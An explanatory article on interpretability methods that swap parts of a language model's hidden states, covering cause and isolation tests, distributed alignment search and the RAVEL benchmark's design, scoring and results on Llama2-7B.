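# Cause and isolation tests for disentangled representations in language models

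## Swapping hidden states between inputs to test where a concept is stored

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its behavior, often report that a language model holds a concept, such as the continent a city is in, in one particular part of its internal state. Cause tests and isolation tests check such claims. In both, the researcher runs the model on one text, replaces the suspected part of its internal state with the values that part takes on a different text, and reads the output. The claim passes the cause test if the output that depends on the concept changes as predicted, and the isolation test if outputs that depend on other concepts stay the same.

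### What a hidden vector holds

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token it keeps a hidden vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds its result to it, so the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Llama2-7B, a Meta model that appears often in this literature, has 32 layers and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers.

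Layers pass information through this vector, so it has to carry many things at once. At the end of the word "Paris", it may carry the country, the continent, the language and much else. Interpretability researchers call each number in the vector a neuron. One concept is typically spread over many neurons, and neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one helps represent several concepts.

The structure of the residual stream gives a reason to expect this. Layers read from and write to the stream through matrices. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could therefore rotate the whole vector space, rotate those matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Nothing in the architecture ties a concept to a single coordinate. Layers can still keep pieces of information separate by writing them along different directions, each a fixed weighted mix of coordinates. Several directions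 together span a subspace.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Their network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and should output true only when both are true. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

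The network outputs true when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. But neither neuron holds $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone, because the weights have rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. Rotating the coordinate system back by 20 degrees gives a first coordinate, $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$, that equals $x_1$ and a second that equals $x_2$.

A concept is localized in part of a vector if the model uses that part when its output depends on the concept. This is a stronger claim than saying that a classifier can detect the concept in the vector, because a classifier can pick up information the model never uses. The concept is also disentangled from others if the same part carries nothing the model uses for those other concepts. In the toy network, $x_1$ is localized and disentangled in the rotated coordinates, but neither cleanly localized nor cleanly disentangled in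 the original ones.

### One swap, step by step

The experiment uses two prompts. The *base input* is the prompt the model is running on when we change its hidden state, and the *source input* supplies the replacement values. The part of the hidden vector we want to replace may not line up with neurons, so we also need a *featurizer*, a function that re-expresses the vector in new coordinates, like the 20-degree rotation above. Ideally, the featurizer has an inverse that maps back to the original coordinates. A *feature* is the set of new coordinates claimed to hold the concept.

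A standard example comes from *RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), a benchmark built on facts about cities and other entities. Suppose a researcher has a candidate feature for "continent" at some layer of Llama2-7B. The base input is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source input is "Tokyo is a large city". The swap then goes like this:

1. Run the model on the source input and take the hidden vector at the last token of "Tokyo" at the chosen layer.
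2. Apply the featurizer to that vector and store the values of the feature.
3. Run the model on the base input up to the same layer, take the vector at the last token of "Paris", and apply the featurizer to it as well.
4. Replace the feature's coordinates with the stored Tokyo values, leaving every other coordinate at its Paris value.
5. Apply the inverse of the featurizer to get an ordinary hidden vector, and put it back where the Paris vector was.
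6. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the next token.

Without the swap the model outputs "Europe". If it now outputs "Asia", that is evidence that the feature carries the continent.

Huang and colleagues swap the hidden state at the last token of the city's name because the model has probably gathered its information about the city by then. (Llama2 splits "Paris" into pieces, the last of which is "is".) The source sentence has nothing to do with continents, so whatever changes the output to "Asia" is something the model routinely represents about Tokyo, rather than an answer it was already computing.

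This operation, called an *interchange intervention*, runs the model on the base input while fixing part of its hidden state to the value it has on the source input. We call this a "swap" for short, although the copying goes in only one direction. Many papers call it "activation patching", and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, propose treating the two terms as synonyms. In practice, some authors also use "patching" for setting activations to zero or adding noise to them. Huang and colleagues prefer values from a real source input because most values that could be written into a hidden state would never occur there on any input, and the model's response to them is hard to interpret.

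### The linear form

When the featurizer is a rotation, the whole replacement fits in one line. Let $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ be the two hidden vectors, and let the feature consist of $k$ directions. Write these directions as the rows of a matrix $W$, and choose them orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and all are at right angles to each other. Then

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

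Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying a vector by $W^\top W$ keeps only the component in the feature's subspace, and multiplying by $I - W^\top W$ keeps the rest. So the new vector is the base vector with its component in the subspace replaced by the source vector's.

In the toy network, copying a neuron and copying along a direction give different outputs. The base input $(0, 1)$ has the hidden vector $(-0.34, 0.94)$, and the source input $(1, 1)$ has $(0.60, 1.28)$. If some part of the hidden state holds $x_1$, copying that part from source to base should make the network compute with 1 and 1 and output true. Copying the neuron $h_1$ gives $(0.60, 0.94)$, which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs false. Copying along the direction $(0.94, 0.34)$ instead replaces the base vector's component along that direction, which is zero, with the source vector's, which is $(0.94, 0.34)$. This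 gives $(0.60, 1.28)$, which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs true.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the same operation as the base vector plus a projected difference, which in the notation above is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

This version shows that a swap has an effect only where the two inputs differ within the subspace. With no directions in $W$, the vector doesn't change. With as many directions as the vector has coordinates, $W^\top W$ is the identity and the source vector replaces the base vector completely. Researchers use this *full-vector swap* as a baseline. It can show that a certain layer and token carry something the output depends on, but, as *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) notes, it does not identify which feature within the state matters. Between these extremes, the researcher chooses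 the number of directions, $k$. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 out of 4,096.

A rotation is only one kind of featurizer. If the linear representation hypothesis is right and models represent concepts along directions, a rotation is enough to find them. Any concepts represented in another way will require a non-linear function. Sparse autoencoders are a popular choice. These networks are trained without concept labels to re-express hidden vectors as many features, with few active at once. Mapping the features back reproduces the original vector only approximately, so some of the change in the output may come from reconstruction error rather than the swap.

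### Predicting the output before running the swap

A swap is a test only if the researcher has predicted its result beforehand. The prediction comes from a *high-level causal model*, a small, explicit algorithm with named variables that the researcher proposes as a description of how the network gets its answer. The researcher then looks for those variables inside the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where".

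For city facts, the algorithm is close to a lookup table. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, uses a version in which the prompt sets three variables for the city's country, continent and language, and a fourth for which attribute the prompt is about. The algorithm outputs the value of that attribute. We can do the swap by hand by running the algorithm on the Paris prompt, overwriting the continent variable with Tokyo's value, and reading off "Asia". This predicted output is the *counterfactual label*.

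In the city example, the counterfactual label is a fact about Tokyo, but a label need not be a fact about either input. In another example from Mueller and colleagues, the causal model for two-digit addition has a variable for the carried one. The base input is "17+25=", where the ones digits add up to 12 and the carry is 1. The source input is "30+47=", where the carry is 0. Replacing the base's carry with 0 makes the tens digit 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the counterfactual label is 32, although the correct answers to the two prompts are 42 and 77. If a network outputs 32 after the corresponding swap, the result would be hard to explain unless the swapped feature acts as the carry.

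A single swap is weak evidence, so researchers average over many. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network's output equals the counterfactual label. A score of 100% for every variable means that every tested swap had the same effect on the network as on the algorithm. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score reduces to ordinary accuracy on the task. Ordinary accuracy can't show where a variable is stored, because the toy network gets every input right regardless of which part we think holds $x_1$.

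This score depends heavily on which pairs are tested. The toy network has four inputs, so there are sixteen combinations of base and source. When the correct direction is swapped, the output matches the counterfactual label on all sixteen. When the incorrect neuron $h_1$ is swapped instead, the output still matches on fifteen, an accuracy of 94%. The counterfactual label is "false" for most pairs, and the network outputs "false" on them whichever part is copied. The two swaps give different results only on the pair worked through above.

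The swaps so far have used a feature that was already known. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the paper with the toy network, finds one by training. It starts from random directions, uses them to perform swaps, and adjusts them by gradient descent so that the network's output moves toward the counterfactual label. The network's weights stay frozen. In a test on a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal, or both unequal), the best interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for DAS and 60% for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

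### Two questions about one feature

If swapping the continent feature works, "Paris is in the continent of" now yields "Asia". A second test uses the same feature and source input but changes the base input to "People in Paris speak". The counterfactual label is then "French", because in the causal model the swap overwrites the continent variable but the language variable keeps its Paris value.

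The directions in $W$ may also encode the language. If so, copying them from the Tokyo input also copies the language, and the output becomes "Japanese".

| Base input | No swap | Feature holds only the continent | Feature also holds the language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | French | Japanese |

The continent prompt gives the same result in the last two columns, so more prompts like it would not reveal the difference. Here the continent is the *target variable*, the concept that the swapped part is supposed to hold, and the language is an *off-target variable*, one whose output the swap should leave unchanged. After a swap, we need to check both whether the output for the target variable takes the source's value and whether the outputs for off-target variables keep the base's values.

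## How cause pairs and isolation pairs are built and labelled

RAVEL (Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models), the source of the Paris and Tokyo example, shows how to build and label the thousands of pairs that a reliable score needs. Mueller and colleagues later reused some of its city questions in MIB, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses RAVEL to score sparse autoencoders.

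### Entities, attributes and prompts

RAVEL covers five types of entity, each with four to six attributes. Every entity has a value for every attribute of its type. Each attribute is the target variable in turn, and the others are then off-target variables.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Templates | Kept for Llama2-7B | Accuracy on kept items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City | country, language, latitude, longitude, timezone, continent | 3,552 | 150 | 800 entities, 90 templates | 97.1% |
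| Nobel laureate | award year, birth year, country of birth, field, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 entities, 60 templates | 94.3% |
| Verb | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular | 986 | 60 | 600 entities, 40 templates | 95.1% |
| Physical object | biological category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 entities, 40 templates | 94.3% |
| Occupation | duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 entities, 30 templates | 96.4% |

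Huang and colleagues picked attributes that are related in different ways. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its timezone helps predict its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are much less correlated, but both are numbers, so their values look alike.

There are two kinds of prompts. An attribute prompt names an entity and stops where the value of one attribute should come, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Some attribute prompts are ordinary sentences, and others are unfinished records in JSON, a common data format. Some begin with a worked example, as in "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in". An entity prompt, such as "Tokyo is a large city", comes from Wikipedia and mentions the entity without leading up to any of its attributes. In Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for RAVEL*, every template has a field for its attribute, which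 is empty for entity prompts.

### Keeping only what the model knows

Suppose a model completes "Quito is in the continent of" with "Africa". If Quito is the source and the swap transfers the continent perfectly, the output will be "Africa". The label is "South America", so the test counts a perfect transfer as a failure.

To limit such cases, Huang and colleagues filtered the data separately for each model. For Llama2-7B, they ranked entities by the model's accuracy over all templates, ranked templates by its accuracy over all entities, and kept the top of each list. Because they removed whole entities and templates rather than individual prompts, the model still gets about 3% of the kept city prompts wrong without any intervention, so even a perfect feature would score around 97% on either test. The scores also cover only 800 of the 3,552 cities, the ones the model answers most accurately.

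For most attributes, filtering counts an answer as correct if it directly matches the stored value, but for latitude and longitude Huang and colleagues accepted anything within 2 of that value. Hugging Face's record for Seattle gives the latitude as 48, while some prompts contain examples with decimals, such as 13.8 for Bangkok. A model that follows this format might correctly answer 47.6 for Seattle, but an exact match would reject it because its whole-number part is 47. For pronunciations, they allowed variant transcriptions. For verb definitions and job duties, they read the outputs themselves and judged whether the answers were sensible.

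### The labelling rule

Each test item consists of a base prompt, a source prompt, a target attribute and a label. The base prompt is always an attribute prompt, so that there is an answer to read. In a cause pair, the base prompt is about the target attribute, and the label is the source entity's value for that attribute. In an isolation pair, the base prompt is about a different attribute, and the label is the base entity's value for that different attribute. The label does not depend on which attribute, if any, the source prompt is about.

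*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Nobel laureates. The base prompt is "Albert Einstein studied the field" and the source prompt is "Poland declared 2011 the Year of Marie Curie". The label is "chemistry" if the target attribute is the field of study, and "physics" if it is the birth year.

Huang and colleagues' code repository stores both possible answers in one record. In its sample record, the base input is "city to country: Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" and the source input is "in what is now southern Vancouver". The `label` field contains "Japan", the correct output when the swap should leave the country unchanged, and the `inv_label` field contains "Canada", the correct output when the swap should change it. The record also lists "Island" as the next word in the source text, so the Wikipedia sentence was about Vancouver Island, not the city. This doesn't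 affect the test, because Llama2-7B processes text from left to right and its hidden vector at "Vancouver" can't reflect a later word.

Here are that record and some further pairs, built by hand from the same rule:

| Target attribute | Base prompt | Source prompt | Pair | Label | Other entity's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country | "Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" | "in what is now southern Vancouver" | Cause | Canada | Japan |
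| Language | "Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" | "in what is now southern Vancouver" | Isolation | Japan | Canada |
| Country | "Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" | "Beijing speaks Chinese. Vancouver speaks" | Cause | Canada | Japan |
| Country | "People in Tokyo speak" | "in what is now southern Vancouver" | Isolation | Japanese | English |
| Country | "Tokyo is a city in the continent of" | "Rome is in Italy. Vancouver is in" | Isolation | Asia | North America |
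| Country | "Rome is in Italy. Tokyo is in" | "Osaka is a large city" | Cause | Japan | Japan |

To turn these labels into scores, let $A$ be the target attribute and $F$ the feature under test. Let $E$ be the base entity and $E'$ the source entity, so that $A_E$ is the base entity's value for $A$ and $A_{E'}$ the source entity's. Write $\mathrm{II}(F, x, x')$ for the model's output on base prompt $x$ after a swap that takes $F$ from source prompt $x'$. The cause score averages over pairs whose base prompt $x_A$ is about $A$:

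$$\mathrm{Cause}(A, F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x') = A_{E'}\,\big]$$

The bracket counts as 1 when the equation inside it holds and 0 when it doesn't. The isolation score does the same for each off-target attribute $B$, with base prompts $x_B$ about $B$, and then averages over those attributes:

$$\mathrm{Iso}(A, F) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x') = B_E\,\big]$$

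Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all attributes for that entity type. RAVEL's overall Disentangle score is the plain average of the two.

Both formulas count an output as correct only if it is one particular word. If swapping the country feature changes "Japan" to "Korea" when the source's country is neither, the swap gets no credit on the cause test. On an isolation pair, any output other than the base value counts as a failure, whether or not it matches the source's value. Every off-target attribute has equal weight. A city has five of them for any given target, so a country feature that always overwrites the language but no other attribute still gets an isolation score of 80%.

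Whether the output should change depends only on whether the base prompt is about the target attribute. A method with access to both the target attribute and the base prompt's attribute could swap the whole vector when they match and do nothing when they don't. It would pass both the cause and isolation tests without finding any feature. DAS can't do this because it applies the same directions to every pair. Sun and colleagues had to prevent it in HyperDAS, a second neural network that takes a description of the target and the model's hidden states on both prompts as input, then selects which tokens and directions to swap. They masked the part of the base prompt that reveals its attribute.

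### How the choice of pairs can mislead

If every source prompt in a test of a country feature resembles "Rome is in Italy. Vancouver is in", a feature that holds the model's upcoming answer, whatever its subject, would pass every cause test. The worked example comes before the city and shows that the answer should be a country, so the model may already be computing "Canada" at "Vancouver". The source prompt "Beijing speaks Chinese. Vancouver speaks" distinguishes this feature from a country feature, because the upcoming answer is "English" and copying it can't produce "Canada". A neutral sentence from Wikipedia has no such answer to copy. RAVEL therefore draws its sources from prompts about the target attribute, prompts about other attributes and neutral text. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues make half of the source prompts about a different attribute from the base prompt. This is particularly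 important because they also run swaps at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to produce its answer.

Pairs of entities that share a value cause a different problem. When Osaka is the source for Tokyo, "Japan" is the correct output on the cause test, but the model would also output it if the swap did nothing. Isolation pairs have the same problem. If a country feature also carries the language, the swap replaces Japanese with Japanese, and the test doesn't detect the leak. How often this happens depends on the number of possible values. RAVEL's cities span six continents, so two random cities share one at least about a sixth of the time. Physical objects have two textures, hard and soft, so two random objects match at least about half the time. Huang and colleagues describe no step that removes such pairs, so scores for attributes with few values are somewhat suspect.

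The two-degree tolerance for coordinates makes more values count as shared. The stored latitude is 49 for Paris and 48 for Seattle. If the tolerance also applies to outputs after a swap, then "49" is correct for both cities, and this pair can't show whether the swap succeeded.

A feature can also pass by fitting its training data too closely. Finding 128 directions in a vector of 4,096 numbers means setting over half a million values, so the feature can fit the peculiarities of particular cities or phrasings. RAVEL checks for each separately. Its Entity setting uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for tuning and a quarter for the final test, with the same templates throughout. Its Context setting divides the templates in these proportions and keeps the entities the same. For Llama2-7B, the city tests contain about 15,000 pairs in the Entity setting and 33,000 in the Context setting.

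New entities are a harder test for a classifier than new templates. Huang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the hidden vector at layer 7. Almost all were 100% accurate on new templates with entities from the training data. On new entities, accuracy fell to 78% for a city's country, 18% for its latitude and 1% for a laureate's birth year. Perfect accuracy on entities from the training data is weak evidence that a classifier has found the attribute itself, since it can get the same result by identifying the entity, such as Paris, and matching it to a memorized answer.

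Memorization doesn't explain all of that drop, though. The classifier scored 0% on the past tense of new verbs, but every verb has its own past tense, so the right answer never occurred in training. A swap doesn't have this limitation because it takes the value from the source instead of picking from a list. At the same layer, swaps with DAS transferred the past tense of new verbs 92% of the time, although the isolation score was only 12%.

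### Precursors in model editing and masking

Researchers were already measuring both kinds of effect in 2022 in work on model editing, which changes a network's weights so that it gives a new answer to a factual question. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each with a false statement to insert. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The neighborhood score is the share of prompts about similar subjects, for which the old answer is still true, where the model gives the old answer the higher probability. Fine-tuning the model GPT-J on each new statement produced an efficacy score of 100% but lowered the neighborhood score from 83.0% to 10.3%.

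Their results also show that the facts used to check for damage have to be close to the edited one. In zsRE, an older test set, the specificity question is about an unrelated fact, and fine-tuning GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on it only from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbors, the same method lowered the score from 78.1% to 40.4%. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) describes a variant of the neighborhood test that puts the edited statement before each prompt.

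CounterFact's neighbors are different subjects with the same relation, whereas RAVEL keeps the subject and changes the relation. RAVEL's closest precursor in this respect is *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023). One of its six criteria, relation specificity, requires that an edit leave unrelated facts about the same subject unchanged. For example, an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling should not change who his mother is.

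But Cohen and colleagues also require an edit to change the facts that follow from it. If an edit moves Rome to France, they expect the language spoken in Rome to change as well. RAVEL's labels instead leave the other attributes unchanged. After a swap that puts Tokyo in Canada, the correct language is still Japanese and the correct continent is still Asia, although no city in Canada is in Asia.

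These labels disagree because they serve different purposes. An editor wants the model's answers to remain consistent with each other. RAVEL is meant to test whether the model stores each attribute separately, and its labels come from a high-level causal model in which each attribute is a separate variable that doesn't depend on the others. If a network computed the continent from the country in a later layer, a perfect swap of the country would also change the continent. RAVEL would count this as a failure of isolation because its causal model wrongly assumes that the two are independent.

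*Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata* (Davies, Nadeau and colleagues, 2023) is the closest precursor in technique. It looks for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch a variable's value when an arithmetic prompt assigns numbers to $x$ and $y$ and then combines them. Each test item has an original prompt, an alternate prompt and the output expected after a swap. In "value dependence" items, which are equivalent to cause pairs, the alternate prompt has a different value of $x$, and the expected output is the alternate prompt's answer. In "operation invariance" items, which are equivalent to isolation pairs, the alternate prompt has a different operation, such as minus instead of plus, and the expected output is still the original prompt's answer. The format is more general than RAVEL's because the expected output may also be a third value that neither prompt would give.

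They then trained a mask that determined which of the model's 1,640 components to swap at the last token. These components are its attention heads, which move information between tokens, and its MLPs, which process each token separately.

| Components swapped | Value dependence | Operation invariance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 91% |
| Ten, from training on value dependence only | 93% | 11% |
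| Ten, from training on both | 84% | 82% |

These percentages are rough because there were only 90 test examples, but the difference between 11% and 82% is far too large to be chance. The mask trained on value dependence alone selected a cluster of MLPs in late layers, which Davies and colleagues suspect write out the finished answer. The mask trained on both selected nine attention heads, mostly in the middle of the model, and one MLP. So a search with cause pairs alone may well have found the upcoming answer instead of the variable. The second mask also worked on multiplication, which was not in its training data, scoring 84% on value dependence and 91% on operation invariance.

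The 18% in the row without any swap is probably another case of the shared-value problem. Davies and colleagues scored only the first digit of each answer, and different answers sometimes begin with the same digit.

### Ontology relations

An ontology is a formal system of classes and their instances, in which some classes are subclasses of others. For example, Amsterdam is an instance of "city". Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, adapted RAVEL's scheme to these relations in a benchmark called MIOE. The target variable is the class of a subject, and the off-target variables are other facts about it. With Amsterdam as base and Australia as source, the prompt "Amsterdam is an instance of" should yield "country" after the intervention, while a prompt for Amsterdam's country should still yield "Netherlands".

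MIOE has 1,099 subjects in 54 classes for the "instance of" relation and 1,113 subjects in 39 classes for "subclass of". Its rules differ from RAVEL's in several ways. The base and source must have different sets of classes, which excludes pairs like Tokyo and Osaka when the target is the country. A pair can still share a class, because two different sets can overlap. An output counts as correct if it belongs to a set of accepted answers, since a subject can belong to several classes and a class can have several names. The scores are averages over groups of items that share a base template, so that templates with many surviving items don't dominate.

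Zhang and colleagues also filter prompts individually, keeping each one only if the model answers it correctly without a swap. This filter is stricter than RAVEL's and has a larger effect here. Qwen3-8B, one of the two models they tested, gives the right class for 94.7% of "instance of" prompts but answers only 64.9% of prompts about other facts correctly, so the filter removes about a third of the possible isolation prompts.

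Leaks can also look different in RAVEL and MIOE because of their subject matter. Every RAVEL city has a language, so a leak can show up as the source's language. In MIOE, the off-target facts depend on the class, and a source from another class may have no value for the fact in question. In that case, a leak can only show up as a damaged answer.

The results on Qwen3-8B are moderate. For "instance of" on new subjects, the best feature at a single layer scored 53% on cause and 66% on isolation. For "subclass of", the scores were 50% and 53%. Swapping at four adjacent layers at once helped, and the best such feature for "instance of" scored 58% and 76%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that swaps can reach the class of a subject, but current methods only partly separate it from the other facts.

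They also found that the scores depend on which subject is the base and which is the source. When an academic journal was the source and an animal the base, the average of the cause and isolation scores was 74%. With the roles reversed, it was 19%. The two directions differed by at least 20 points in 30% to 42% of the class pairs compared, depending on the model and relation. Some of these gaps may be noise, because a direction needed only five cause items and five isolation items to qualify, and two changed outputs in a set that small can move the average by 20 points.

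## Why a high cause score alone overstates localization

A feature that holds both a city's continent and its language passes the cause test for the continent as easily as one that holds only the continent. Adding the latitude or the timezone would make no difference either. In general, any feature that contains the target variable can pass the cause test, whatever else it contains. (The exception is an addition that changes which question the model answers, such as the attribute the source prompt is about.)

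A high cause score therefore shows that a feature is sufficient, meaning that copying it is enough to change the output as predicted. It doesn't show that the feature holds only the target variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for refusals in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that if a researcher makes a model refuse requests by changing its hidden state, the result shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism.

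### Swapping everything

The largest possible feature is the whole hidden vector. Replacing the full vector at the last token of "Paris" with the corresponding vector for "Tokyo" brings in all the information about Tokyo that the vector contains at that layer. If later layers use this vector to determine the continent, the swap passes the cause test, even though it doesn't show which part of the vector encodes the continent.

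An even larger swap, which copies the vectors of all tokens at one layer, also passes the cause test. If the source prompt has the same length as the base prompt and differs from it only in the city, the model must then give exactly the output it gives on the source prompt, because each later layer depends only on the output of the layer before it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove this identity for every layer and any model weights, and use it as a reference point for other swaps. The cause score on such pairs is therefore the model's accuracy on the source prompts. A model that gives the correct continent for every source prompt scores 100%, but the researcher learns nothing from that score about how the model stores continents.

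The full-vector swap fails on isolation pairs because it also changes attributes that should stay the same. After the swap, the model completes "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese" instead of "French". On RAVEL's new entities, the swap's Disentangle score averages only 40.5% across the five entity types. Mueller and colleagues report that the swap fails completely on isolation pairs in MIB.

### Two attributes in a plane

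A hidden vector with two coordinates is enough to show how a much smaller feature can pass the cause test and fail the isolation test. Let the sign of the first coordinate be the target attribute and the sign of the second be the off-target attribute. The base vector is $(1, 1)$ and the source vector is $(-1, -1)$, so the two inputs differ in both attributes. The feature is a single direction at an angle $\theta$ from the first axis, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. With the swap formula for linear features, the new vector is

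$$h_{\text{new}} = \big(-\cos 2\theta - \sin 2\theta,\;\; \cos 2\theta - \sin 2\theta\big)$$

The swap passes the cause test if the first coordinate becomes negative, and it passes the isolation test if the second stays positive. Opposite directions define the same swap, so angles from −90° to 90° cover every case.

| Direction $\theta$ | Vector after the swap | Cause | Isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
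| −45° | (1, 1) | fails | passes |
| 0° | (−1, 1) | passes | passes |
| 15° | (−1.37, 0.37) | passes | passes |
| 30° | (−1.37, −0.37) | passes | fails |
| 45° | (−1, −1) | passes | fails |
| 60° | (−0.37, −1.37) | passes | fails |
| 90° | (1, −1) | fails | fails |

The swap passes the cause test for every angle between −22.5° and 67.5°, but within that range it passes the isolation test only up to 22.5°. So half of the directions that pass the cause test fail the isolation test. At 45°, swapping along a single direction has the same effect as swapping the full vector, because the two inputs differ only along that direction.

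At 15° and 30°, the first coordinate has the same value, −1.37, and only the second coordinate differs. Measuring the size of the effect on the target attribute, however precisely, therefore cannot distinguish the two angles on this pair.

If the source is instead $(-1, 1)$, which has the same off-target attribute as the base, the new vector is $(-\cos 2\theta,\; 1 - \sin 2\theta)$. The swap passes the cause test between −45° and 45°. The second coordinate is never negative, so isolation never fails, and even the full-vector swap passes both tests. The same problem arises with entities that share a value, such as Tokyo and Osaka. An isolation pair is informative only if its source and base differ in the off-target attribute.

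A wider variety of cause pairs can partly make up for the lack of an isolation test. If the base is $(1, -1)$ and the source is $(-1, 1)$, directions between −67.5° and 22.5° pass the cause test. Only directions between −22.5° and 22.5° pass on both this pair and the original one, and they all pass the isolation test on both pairs too. So when the attributes vary independently, cause pairs can be enough to pin down a single direction. But attributes of real entities are correlated. Most cities in Asia don't have French as their language, and pairs that break such patterns are scarce. More variety also doesn't rule out features that are too large, because the full-vector swap passes the cause test on every one of these pairs.

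### What training on the cause test rewards

DAS is usually trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so training favors swaps that push the output further even after the answer has changed.

Suppose that, in the plane, the model is more confident about the target attribute the further the first coordinate is from zero. With the original pair, the swap moves this coordinate furthest at 22.5°, where it reaches −1.41, past the source's value of −1. At this angle, the second coordinate is zero. Training for the largest effect on the target would therefore lead to the edge of the range where isolation holds.

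Tanyel and Ayvaz show that this is a general pattern. If the output depends on the state along one fixed direction, then to a first approximation the most effective swap uses the direction halfway between that one and the average difference between source and base. When the angle between the two is $\varphi$, the effect of this swap relative to a full-vector swap is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\varphi}\right)$$

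In the plane, $\varphi$ is 45°, which gives 1.207. The part moves the output 21% further than the whole difference between the two vectors does, because the rest of the difference moves it in the opposite direction.

They measured the same excess in language models. On a RAVEL task about the languages of cities, they trained one DAS direction in Llama-3.2-3B, at the last state before the output. On all 100 test pairs, it moved the output further than a full-vector swap, which copies the entire state. Inside the network, across six small models and many tasks, they found 16,489 places where DAS had a significantly larger effect than the full-vector swap. At 8,800 of these, DAS also made the model prefer the source's answer on significantly more pairs (a median of 33%, against 16% for the full-vector swap). Most of the excess disappeared when they replaced cross-entropy with a loss that rewards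 matching the effect of the full-vector swap.

These results indicate that the training objective alone can raise a cause score above that of the full-vector swap, so a higher score is not enough to show that the method has separated the variable from surrounding noise.

Even a well-chosen direction can affect other concepts if their directions aren't at right angles to it. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) analyzes a model that computes each concept's value by projecting the hidden vector onto that concept's direction. Raising one concept's value by some amount then changes another's by that amount times the cosine of the angle between their directions. This change is zero at 90° and half the intended one at 60°. A cause test on the first concept doesn't measure the change in the second.

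### DAS and multi-task DAS on cities

Huang and colleagues compared features from DAS with features from a version of DAS whose training includes isolation pairs. In the notation of RAVEL's scores, with $\mathrm{II}$ now standing for the model's next-token probabilities after the swap and $\mathrm{CE}$ for cross-entropy, the loss for DAS is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}}(A, F) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x'),\, A_{E'}\big)$$

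Only prompts about the target attribute $A$ appear in it. If the feature also overwrites the language, the loss doesn't increase. Multi-task DAS (MDAS) adds the average loss over the off-target attributes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDAS}}(A, F) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x_A, x'),\, A_{E'}\big) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}| - 1} \sum_{B \neq A} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(F, x_B, x'),\, B_E\big)$$

The second term penalizes the feature whenever a swap makes the base entity's own value for $B$ less likely. The average weights cause and isolation equally, so for cities the single cause term counts as much as the five isolation terms together.

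These are the results for Llama2-7B on cities that were not in the training data, in percent:

| Target attribute | DAS cause | DAS isolation | MDAS cause | MDAS isolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continent | 86.4 | 67.3 | 69.2 | 92.1 |
| Country | 83.8 | 30.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |
| Language | 74.0 | 36.3 | 51.7 | 86.4 |
| Latitude | 63.2 | 52.7 | 47.6 | 91.4 |
| Longitude | 56.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 93.1 |
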